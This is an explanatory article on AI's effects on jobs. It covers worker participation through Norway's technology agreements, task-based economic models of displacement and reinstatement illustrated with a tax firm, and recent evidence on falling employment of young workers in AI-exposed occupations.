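# How workers, firms and governments adapt to AI at work: displacement, worker involvement and support measures

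## What adapting to AI at work involves

Adapting to AI at work covers what workers, firms and governments do when software starts to do tasks that people are paid for, such as drafting letters, answering customers or checking forms. Firms choose the tools and reorganise jobs around them. Employees try to influence those choices, alone or through representatives. Governments set the rules for how employees can do this and fund much of the help for people who lose work. That help includes unemployment benefit, retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

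### From exposure to job loss

A tax preparer's job might consist of ten tasks, including collecting a client's papers, typing in the figures, looking up deductions and answering letters from the tax office. If AI could do or speed up six of the ten, the occupation's exposure is 60%. Adoption means actual use of AI by a worker or a firm. The preparer's employer may have bought software for two of the six tasks, or for none, because the software costs too much or clients dislike it.

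People who write about AI and jobs often confuse exposure with adoption. In July 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures that are all called exposure, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, summarised the comparison. Two of them track real use, one through conversations with the chatbot Claude and the other through conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. For a third, human experts judge which skills AI could replace. A fourth uses ChatGPT's own ratings of its usefulness on each task, and the fifth counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The last three give systematically higher results than the two that track real use, and the measures disagree most about telemarketers, writers and tax preparers, jobs often described as at risk. The Claude and Copilot figures measure adoption, and the job advertisements don't fit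 either category well. A headline about "highly exposed" tax preparers therefore doesn't mean much unless readers know which measure it uses.

Once a firm adopts an AI tool, the job changes. In tax preparation, software that reads a client's scanned papers and enters the figures without anyone typing is an example of automation, while software that drafts an answer about a deduction for the preparer to check and correct is an example of augmentation. The same program can do both, and the firm sets the mix by deciding which steps still need a person.

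Displacement, the loss of a job or of paid tasks because a technology now does the work, is a further step that may not follow. Suppose a firm's ten tax preparers complete 2,000 returns a season, and software cuts the time per return by a third. The firm now needs fewer than seven preparers for the same work, but if lower prices bring in 3,000 returns, it needs all ten. A firm that does shrink can leave vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing anyone, in which case the loss falls on people who would have been hired. This may partly explain why the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that there was no widespread displacement, but that there was a 19% employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

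### Who has a say, and how much

The firm in this example chose which tasks to hand over to AI, what to buy and whether to cut jobs. Worker participation covers every way employees influence such choices, and it comes in three degrees.

Employers inform employees or their representatives by telling them what they plan, and consult them by hearing their views before deciding. *The Basic Agreement 2022-2025* (2023), a contract between Norway's main trade union confederation, LO, and the employers' organisation Virke, defines both in its rules for multinational companies. Information has to come early enough, and in enough detail, for representatives to assess the likely impact. Consultation is an exchange of views that lets them give an opinion on the proposed action within a reasonable time, but management still decides. Under the *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), an earlier contract between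 LO and the employers' confederation N.A.F., management had to give reasons when it overrode the shop stewards, the union's elected representatives in a workplace. A firm that failed to inform the stewards owed dismissed employees at least two months' pay, counted from the day the stewards heard of the dismissals.

Co-determination means the employer needs the employees' agreement. Knuth (1992), in *Shaping work and technology*, calls such a right enforceable when employees' representatives can veto a plan and propose their own, and either side can take a deadlock to an arbitration board whose decision binds both.

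Several groups use these rights, and they get involved at different stages of an AI project. A project usually starts with planning which tasks to use AI for and why, followed by purchase, a pilot with a few users, roll-out to everyone, and monitoring in daily use.

| Who acts | Means of influence | Where this matters at the tax firm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual preparers | Joining project groups, testing, reporting errors | Mostly the pilot, the roll-out and monitoring |
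| Works council: a body that a workplace's employees elect, with legal rights towards the employer, separate from a union | Information, consultation and, on some matters in some countries, co-determination; written deals with the employer, known as works agreements | Any stage, provided the council hears of the plan before the firm signs a contract |
| Trade union | Collective agreements, which are binding contracts with an employer or employers' association; training and advice for representatives | Before any project, through rules that later purchases must meet, and afterwards in disputes |
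| Tripartite body: a standing body of government, unions and employers | Advice on laws, guidance and training | Outside the firm, with little hold on a single purchase |

Unions and employers' organisations, when they negotiate with each other, go by the name of social partners.

When workers participate matters as much as the formal degree of their participation. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) distinguishes participation, which is involvement in developing a system, from influence, which is the power to make design decisions. A preparer who tests a program for two weeks has participated, but probably has little influence if the firm signed a three-year contract the month before.

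Knuth describes a German firm that addressed this problem. Its management had bought an information system that worked badly and recorded how individual users performed. The works council demanded a shutdown, the dispute went to arbitration, and management dropped the system before the arbitration board could rule. For the second attempt, management drew up a framework agreement with the union and a consultant. It required management to tell the works council about a new system before serious talks with vendors began. If employees had concerns about the system, the council could set up a project group of up to six workers and one council member, with two paid hours a week and access to outside experts. Two managers and two council delegates then had to approve each final decision unanimously, after at least two meetings if they disagreed. Project groups could also object to systems already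 in use.

Either side could cancel the deal with three months' notice. Knuth presents it as best practice and describes such deals as rare. Management had agreed partly because German law already let works councils veto devices that could monitor performance. Monitoring is also a concern at the tax firm. A program that logs how long each preparer spends on a return is a step towards algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work, or helps decide on hiring and dismissal.

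### The Norwegian data agreements

Norwegian metalworkers faced this imbalance of knowledge in the late 1960s, when engineering firms were installing numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions. Local branches asked the Iron and Metal Workers' Union for advice, but it had none to give. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) describes how the union's 1970 congress resolved to resist systems that treat people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". The union then applied for public research money so that it could know at least as much as the employers did. The sector's employers' organisation tried to move the project to an institute it preferred, but the union refused. According to *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975), this was the first major research project in Norway that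 a union conducted without employers.

The project ran from January 1971 to the spring of 1973 under Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center. The researchers first studied planning and control systems, but the workplace representatives couldn't see how the studies would help them, and Nygaard feared the reports would go unread. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore decided to count as results only union actions that gave members more influence over data systems. The team wrote a textbook for shop stewards, and union branches at four firms investigated their own workplaces. One branch evaluated a new control system, and another evaluated the plans for a new factory building.

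The first agreement came soon after, at the tyre maker Viking-Askim. Management wanted a data system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard for help in the talks. Employees won the right to information and to take part in the design, introduction and use of data systems. Elgsaas and Hegna call this agreement the world's first of its kind and date it to 1974, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig date it to 1973. A national framework agreement between LO and the employers' confederation followed in late April 1975, according to LO's annual report for that year. It covered computer systems of direct importance to employees and their working conditions, and systems that store personal data.

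The revised framework by LO and N.A.F. (1982) required firms to explain planned systems in language a layperson could follow, early enough for shop stewards to respond before the firm carried out its decision. Employees could choose a special representative for technology, who had access to all documents on equipment and programs and a right to the necessary training. The firm had to define what each computer system was for, and could extend its use only after discussions with the shop stewards. It also had to state which personal data the system would collect, and work with the stewards to write rules for storing and using that data.

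The framework mostly provided rights to information and consultation, although its text uses the term "co-determination". Stewards could bring in outside experts at the firm's expense, but only with management's consent. Disagreements over local agreements went to the national organisations. The framework gave employees no general veto and did not guarantee jobs. Firms had to consider effects on employment when they assessed a system, but they could still go ahead with it.

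In 1977 a new Working Environment Act extended the core of this to every enterprise in Norway. Workers had to receive continuous information about planning systems, training in them, and a part in designing them. Course slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace section 4-2 of the present Act to the same union agreements. The projects also gave rise to participatory design, in which designers and users develop a system together. *Participatory AI* (2025) applies this method to AI.

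It is harder to say how much difference the agreements made. Nygaard, their chief advocate, claims in a New Zealand newspaper report, The Press' *Agreements on new technology 'still few'* (1980), that they covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces. Elgsaas and Hegna credit union involvement for the largely peaceful arrival of computers in Norwegian workplaces, but Elgsaas had sat on the metalworkers' steering committee. By contrast, Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler, who argued in 1992 that the Scandinavian research had had little or no effect on society. The model may also be weak outside the factories where it began. Payne (2022), in *They tell us after they've decided things*, cites Alsos and Trygstad's suggestion that it has few equivalents in Norwegian retail, but adds that research had yet to test this.

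### Why speed makes this urgent

The 1977 Act came seven years after the metalworkers' resolution. That pace was tolerable because computers spread slowly, but a number of prominent economists doubt that AI will. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

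The text has only four sentences, as KSAT (2026), a Texas broadcaster, noted. The first three say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that the results could include large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. Only the fourth uses "must" rather than "may" or "could", and it calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

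The statement does not estimate job losses, give probabilities or name any policy. Axios attributes the statement's broad support to this vagueness. The list of those who must act also omits workers, unions and employers' organisations, a more telling gap for anyone interested in participation.

The organisers argued for urgency in the accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). "Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," said Anton Korinek, one of the four, while AI may allow only a few years. This is a forecast by someone close to the technology. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) notes that Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

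If the forecast is right, though, the effect on people like the tax preparer depends on how fast the occupation shrinks. Suppose it has to shrink by a third and 3% of preparers retire each year. With no new hiring, retirement alone would achieve the cut in about 13 years, without dismissals. If the same cut has to happen in three years, retirement would cover about 9% of the workforce, and nearly a quarter would have to lose their jobs some other way.

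Forecasts of total employment don't capture this. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from the month before the statement. Half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains. Even with no net change, many preparers could be dismissed, as long as other employers hired as many people for other work.

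John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, opposes the call to act. He wrote that policymakers would be steering "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that nobody regrets that the steam engine wasn't steered. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who signed the call, argues that steering has to come first because the present focus on artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

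Cochrane's objection applies most strongly to measures that require a government to pick the right technology. The Norwegian framework instead required firms to explain their plans for any system early and in plain words, and the parties could write that rule in 1975 without knowing what computers would become. Firms can fairly complain that following it takes time. The rule's general wording seems to cover AI too. When LO and NHO renewed the Basic Agreement until the end of 2029, the changes listed in their *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) included a promise of "real" influence for employees but did not mention AI. The framework's weaker point is probably expertise, which also troubled the metalworkers in 1970. *Shaping the transition*, an OECD working paper, lists insufficient expertise and resources among the difficulties that AI poses for unions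 and employers' organisations.

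## How AI removes some work and creates other work

In the earlier example, all ten tax preparers kept their jobs only if cheaper returns brought in enough new clients. Economists often analyze such cases with the task model of Pascual Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who signed the July call to act. Most of the evidence behind the model comes from robots and office software rather than AI, but its logic doesn't depend on the kind of machine.

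### People or machines, task by task

A firm in the model makes its product by completing a set of tasks, and it gives each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. The cost of having a person do a task once is their hourly wage divided by the number of times they can do it in an hour. A tax preparer who earns $40 an hour and types in the figures for five returns an hour costs the firm $8 per return. If software can do the typing for $1 per return, the firm automates it. Software may also be able to draft letters to the tax office, but if drafting and correcting a letter this way costs $12 and a preparer can write it for $10, the preparer keeps writing the letters. This is one reason why firms use AI for fewer tasks than it could do.

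When a task moves to software, the people who did it lose that work, which economists call the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, so the firm can lower its price and sell more, and its clients can spend what they save on other things. Both raise demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. In this reinstatement effect, the new tasks replace some of the work that people lost.

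For a whole economy, the demand for labour is the total that employers pay in wages:

wage bill = value of output × labour's share of that value

The productivity effect raises the value of output, displacement lowers labour's share, and reinstatement raises it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) applied this breakdown to industry data in *Automation and New Tasks* and attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

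For a single firm, Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, derives a formula that compares an adopter with similar firms that have not adopted. In plain notation it reads:

change in employment = (E − S) × C − D

E is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. S measures how readily the firm shifts work from the tasks people still do to the automated ones, which are now cheaper. C is the fall in the cost of making one unit, and D is the share of people's work per unit that the machine takes over. The formula holds wages and the rest of the economy fixed and assumes that the firm passes its whole saving on to customers.

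### A department of 100 people

Suppose a larger tax firm has 100 people preparing returns, and each return costs 100 units, of which 80 is their pay and 20 is everything else. AI cuts labour time per return by 20%, which reduces pay to 64, and the software adds 2. The new cost is 64 + 20 + 2 = 86.

If the firm sold no more returns than before, it would need 80 people. But a 14% price cut brings in more clients. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 8%, and the firm needs 80 × 1.08, or about 86 people. At 1.5, sales rise by about 25%, and the department stays at about 100. The break-even elasticity is just under 1.5. (The formula gives the same answers with S set to zero and changes measured in logarithms, which makes C 0.15 and D 0.22.) A firm that faces little competition and keeps its old price would need only the 80, because it would have no price cut to bring in more clients.

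Labour's share falls in both cases. Pay was 80% of the cost of a return and is now 74% (64 out of 86). This is the model's firmest prediction about adopting firms, and Restrepo finds broad support for it in studies of robots, computer-controlled machine tools and business software.

AI can reduce employment in an industry even when each firm faces elastic demand. Restrepo warns that studies of single firms can't show what automation does to total employment, because an adopter grows partly by taking customers from its rivals. A single firm's elasticity is normally above 1, since its price cut attracts other firms' clients. Elasticity for the whole industry can be below 1, because people don't file more tax returns when the price falls. The first firm to buy the software might keep all 100 preparers while its competitors shrink. Once every firm has bought it, each could end up with about 86.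 Clients then spend about 7% less on returns in total, and the money they save supports jobs in other trades, though seldom for the same people.

The example also assumes that wages stay put and that no new tasks appear. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| What happens | Cost per return (was 100) | Staff at elasticity 0.5 | Staff at elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as described above | 86 | 86 | 100 |
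| The same, and preparers' wages fall by 5% | 83 | 88 | 106 |
| The same, and preparers' wages rise by 5% | 89 | 85 | 95 |
| The same, but checking the AI's entries takes 10% of the old labour time | 94 | 93 | 99 |
| The AI costs 14 per return instead of 2 | 98 | 81 | 82 |

Wages are likely to fall if many firms adopt AI at the same time and the preparers they let go compete for the remaining jobs. Lower wages save some jobs, but everyone who stays earns less. Wages could instead rise if the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it.

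In the checking row, the new task of checking the software's work saves seven jobs when demand is weak but eliminates about one when demand is strong. Clients don't value a return more because someone checked the software, so the extra work only raises its price. A new task helps more when it produces something clients want. If the firm starts a tax-planning service that needs ten people, the department has 96 staff when demand is weak and 110 when it is strong.

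### So-so automation

In the last row of the table, the AI takes over as much work as before, but the firm saves only 2% of its costs instead of 14%. The tasks cost 16 when people did them and 14 now, so buying the software is still rational. Price and sales barely change, and about 18 or 19 people lose their jobs whichever elasticity applies. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, meaning technology that is just good enough to replace people but doesn't make anyone much richer.

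A machine that cuts costs a lot is often less of a threat to workers than one that cuts them only slightly, at least at the same level of displacement. Restrepo shows that automation can lower the real wages of the displaced group only if the cost savings are small and the workers find it hard to move to other tasks. If they can move easily, the loss spreads thinly over many groups and the productivity gain outweighs it. If the savings are large, the extra demand outweighs the displacement for everyone.

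Whether a tool is so-so depends on its price, its quality and workers' wages, all of which can change. In the last row, if wages fell by more than 12.5%, people would be cheaper than the AI again, and the firm would have no reason to keep it. If the software improved until it cost 2, it would become the productive tool in the first row. AI is improving fast enough for this to be plausible, although better AI will also take over more tasks, which raises D as well as C.

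### Who gets the new tasks

Economies have historically created a lot of new work. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of research by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs that did not exist before 1970. These jobs pay more than existing ones do for similar workers because few people have the skills yet, and the premium shrinks as others learn them. The premium is four times as large for new work created by technology as for new work created by changing tastes or demographics, such as conference planning.

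The new tasks mostly go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, and graduates have an advantage at every age. In 1950 much of the new work was in factories and offices. Now the largest part is professional and managerial, while new work for people without a degree tends to be in health and personal services, which pay less.

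There is some evidence that public spending, like technology, can create new tasks and not just more of the old ones. The US government commissioned large factories during the Second World War. In 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was slightly higher, by 0.35 percentage points, in the counties that got one than in similar counties. There had been no such difference in 1940.

### What happens to the rest of the job

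When a task disappears, the value of the tasks left behind also changes. The basic model counts only the lost work, so it gets some cases wrong. For example, it predicts a similar fate for accounting clerks and inventory clerks, because both did a lot of routine work that computers took over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that the two jobs changed in opposite ways. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

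In their explanation, the effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks computers take over. Computers took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left the problem-solving, which fewer people can do. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as checking prices against records, and left counting and stocking shelves, which nearly anyone can do. When a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. Losing its hard tasks opens the job to more people, who enter at lower pay. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Their wages fell, and there are now many more drivers.

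The pattern holds across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official job descriptions, treating rare words that appear only in particular fields as signs of specialised work. This measure is indirect, but it does predict pay. Their explanation of employment is less secure. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because clerks became so productive that firms did not need additional work from them, as in the tax department example, where demand was weak.

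Two programs with the same exposure score could therefore affect tax preparers in opposite ways. A program that types in figures would leave the firm with fewer, better-paid specialists, while one that finds deductions would leave people collecting papers from clients, a lower-paid job that more people could do.

The quality of one task can also affect the value of another. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which one weak step spoils the whole, as a failed seal (the O-ring) destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose the value of a tax return is the quality of the data entry multiplied by the quality of the advice. If the data entry is 80% right, a ten-point improvement in the advice adds only eight points to the result. If software gets the entry 100% right, the same improvement adds ten, and the preparer has more time to make it. Automating part of the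 job therefore raises the value of the rest, and labour income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate displacement in jobs like this. The argument stops applying once software can also do the advice, since the preparer then has no task left to concentrate on. This limit matters because AI is improving fast.

The order of tasks also affects which ones AI does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI is more likely to do a step in a workflow when it also does the neighbouring steps. If AI reads the papers, enters the figures and checks the totals, a person may need to check the work only once, at the end. If people did other steps in between, someone would have to hand over the work each time. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person could do more cheaply, contrary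 to the simple cost rule.

### Why firms may automate too fast

A firm that follows the cost rule ignores what happens to the people it displaces. This can be criticized as unfair, but Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that it can also be inefficient, even by a standard that ignores how income is distributed.

In one economic model, automation lowers wages in one occupation and raises them in others. Workers in the first occupation want to move, but they only occasionally get the chance, some go through unemployment or retraining on the way, and their skills are worth less in the new job. Their income drops and then partly recovers. Workers who expect to earn more later would like to borrow to get through the bad years, but most displaced workers have few savings, and banks lend little against a job that someone hopes to find.

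A hypothetical example shows how this leads to too much automation. A preparer loses $10,000 of pay this year because of AI, but earns an extra $12,000 five years later because automation has raised pay in the preparer's new occupation. At a market interest rate of 3% a year, the later gain is worth about $10,400 today, which is more than the loss. Firms discount future money at roughly this rate because they answer to owners who can borrow and save freely. A preparer who can't pay the rent and could borrow only at 20% would value the later gain at about $4,800. The firm therefore automates at a pace that the preparer would pay to slow down.

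Beraja and Zorzi calibrate their model to the United States and find that automation reaches half of its final extent in 16 years if nobody intervenes, and that 22 years would be better. A temporary tax could slow it to that pace. The overall gain would be modest, equivalent to 0.20% more consumption. Workers in the automated occupations would gain 0.80%, but other workers would lose 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. In the theoretical part of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi show that a government could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else, but the policy in the calibrated model does not achieve this. In their 2022 draft, they estimated the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. The direction of the result therefore seems fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on the model's design.

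The efficiency argument for slowing automation fails in several situations. If displaced workers immediately find equally lasting work, their income doesn't dip and recover, so they have no reason to borrow, even though they may be permanently poorer. The argument also fails for workers who will never find better work, because they have no higher future income to borrow against, and for workers who can borrow freely, because they weigh present against future income as the firm does. It would also fail if workers could buy insurance before their occupation was automated, or if the government paid them enough to cover the temporary loss of income. Beraja and Zorzi consider payments on that scale unlikely, partly because a government would have to know who needs them and tax others to fund them.

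They also expect the argument to be weaker for AI that works with language, since it tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. This is probably right for lawyers and accountants with savings. It is less convincing for call-centre staff, or for a trainee tax preparer whose income may still rise a lot and who has had no time to save.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

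Automating trainees' work raises a further difficulty, because they learn by doing it. A junior who types figures into tax returns for two years sees hundreds of them and watches how an experienced preparer handles the unusual ones. Firms that automate the typing save money now, but if they therefore hire fewer juniors, they or their competitors may have too few experienced preparers in ten years.

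*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automating junior work can slow growth even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Its model concerns tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working next to someone and can't get from a manual. Each junior works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Suppose the best tax preparer in town employs four juniors, and a mediocre one can't afford any. With new software, the best preparer needs only two. The other two go to the mediocre preparer, who can now hire. All four have jobs and the town produces more tax returns than before, but only two of them, instead of four, will become as skilled as the best preparer. Growth then slows because the next generation has fewer top experts to train juniors.

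Juniors usually can't pay for a better training place, even though it would raise their earnings for decades. They lack the money, and banks are reluctant to lend it because they can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. The most juniors can do is work for very little, as they already do at top professional firms, where they work very long hours for their pay. Once software does a junior's work for less, even free labour is worth little to the expert who would train them. The best experts also have no reason to consider how their teaching benefits people who will later work elsewhere.

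Skills may instead spread faster if software saves the expert enough time to take on many more clients, because the expert may then employ six juniors rather than two. New tasks that need junior labour have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked which experts the affected juniors end up working for. In the basic model, juniors learn only from the person who employs them, so the loss would be smaller if AI tools can teach some of what experts know. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes the evidence on the argument's first step, that AI reduces demand for junior workers, as unresolved.

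The interests of junior and senior staff can also diverge when employees bargain over AI. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, considers protections that keep a job's tasks from being split up. Such a protection can save the top job and still eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. At the tax firm, senior preparers might win a guarantee that their job stays whole, with software doing the typing that juniors used to do. Everyone in the negotiations would keep their job, but applicants the firm never hired would lose out.

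## What has happened to jobs so far

Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to a regular survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The estimated time saved was 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours, or 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) combine these figures to calculate that each hour of AI use saves about 22 minutes.

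Workers may overestimate how much time AI saves them. But even if their estimates are right and employers had used all the saved time to cut jobs, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%. A loss of that size is hard to detect in national statistics, so researchers look for it in the occupations and age groups where it should be largest.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, a payroll company whose US clients employ more than 26 million workers. They follow the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of each task.

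Employment in this sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement across the economy.

Young workers are the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The much-quoted 19% is the gap between these two groups after those changes (if both started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110). About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment in this age group fell by only 2%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

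On the study's present measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported 13%, but it used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing that figure with 19% overstates the increase.

Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers left their jobs at a lower rate, voluntarily or not, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as elsewhere. At a tax firm, for example, the juniors would keep their jobs but the firm would hire fewer new ones the next year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, so dismissals may play some part.

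Slower job growth for young workers is also linked to the use of AI for automation rather than augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to measure how often people use AI to automate each occupation's tasks and how often they use it to augment their own work. Where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation was not linked to slower growth for young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Young employment also fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most. These results fit the task model, although conversations with one chatbot are a rough guide to what employers have automated.

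Base pay has grown at about the same rate in jobs more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. The payroll figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs, so some changes in pay could be missing from the data.

### Doubts about the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They tested how much of the gap remains when they compare only occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives the results for ages 22 to 25, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Chance is an unlikely explanation only if a gap is at least about twice its standard error.

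| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Holding education constant halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, so without this adjustment, anything else that hurt young graduates after 2022, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Worse schooling can't explain the whole gap, because exposed occupations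 with few graduates have lost young workers too.

 exposed occupations with few graduates have lost young workers too.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. By mid-2020, young people's employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. The later fall could be due to the arrival of ChatGPT or to anything else that began around then. After adjusting for changes at each firm, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to factors other than AI.

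The sample is also unrepresentative of the country, because it includes only firms that stayed in the ADP records throughout and has too many large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing much faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this. The Stanford gap is probably a fair guide to young office workers but too large for young workers in general. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson,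 Chandar and Chen write that no single study, including their own, is definitive.

### Other records of young people's jobs

Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state using data that link employers to their employees. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. It held steady in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the young workforce it is measured against had shrunk. Young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

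Tucker finds that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. That is very early for AI to have changed the work itself, because few firms can have reorganised jobs around a chatbot within weeks. Employers may have held back hiring because they expected AI to do more later, or something else may have changed at the same time. Tucker also finds some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

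The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, supports the direction of these findings more strongly than their size. Dallas Fed economists repeated the Stanford comparison with CPS data and also found falling employment among young workers in highly exposed jobs. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, for example from education. Layoffs explain little of the decline, and the effect on overall unemployment has been slight.

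Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used data from the US Current Population Survey up to September 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to older workers, although the number of young people in those jobs barely changed. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight, the decline shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

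Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that since late 2022 employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not visibly dropped. Other French research, which Meng and Chen cite, finds that employers also end fewer young people's contracts in highly exposed jobs. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure, so AI is less likely to explain the decline.

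### What happened at firms that adopted AI

A comparison of occupations can't show whether the firms that hired fewer juniors were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. With the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, and linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The latest survey round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

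Many workers had already used chatbots for work. At workplaces that did nothing to promote them, about 40% had done so and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

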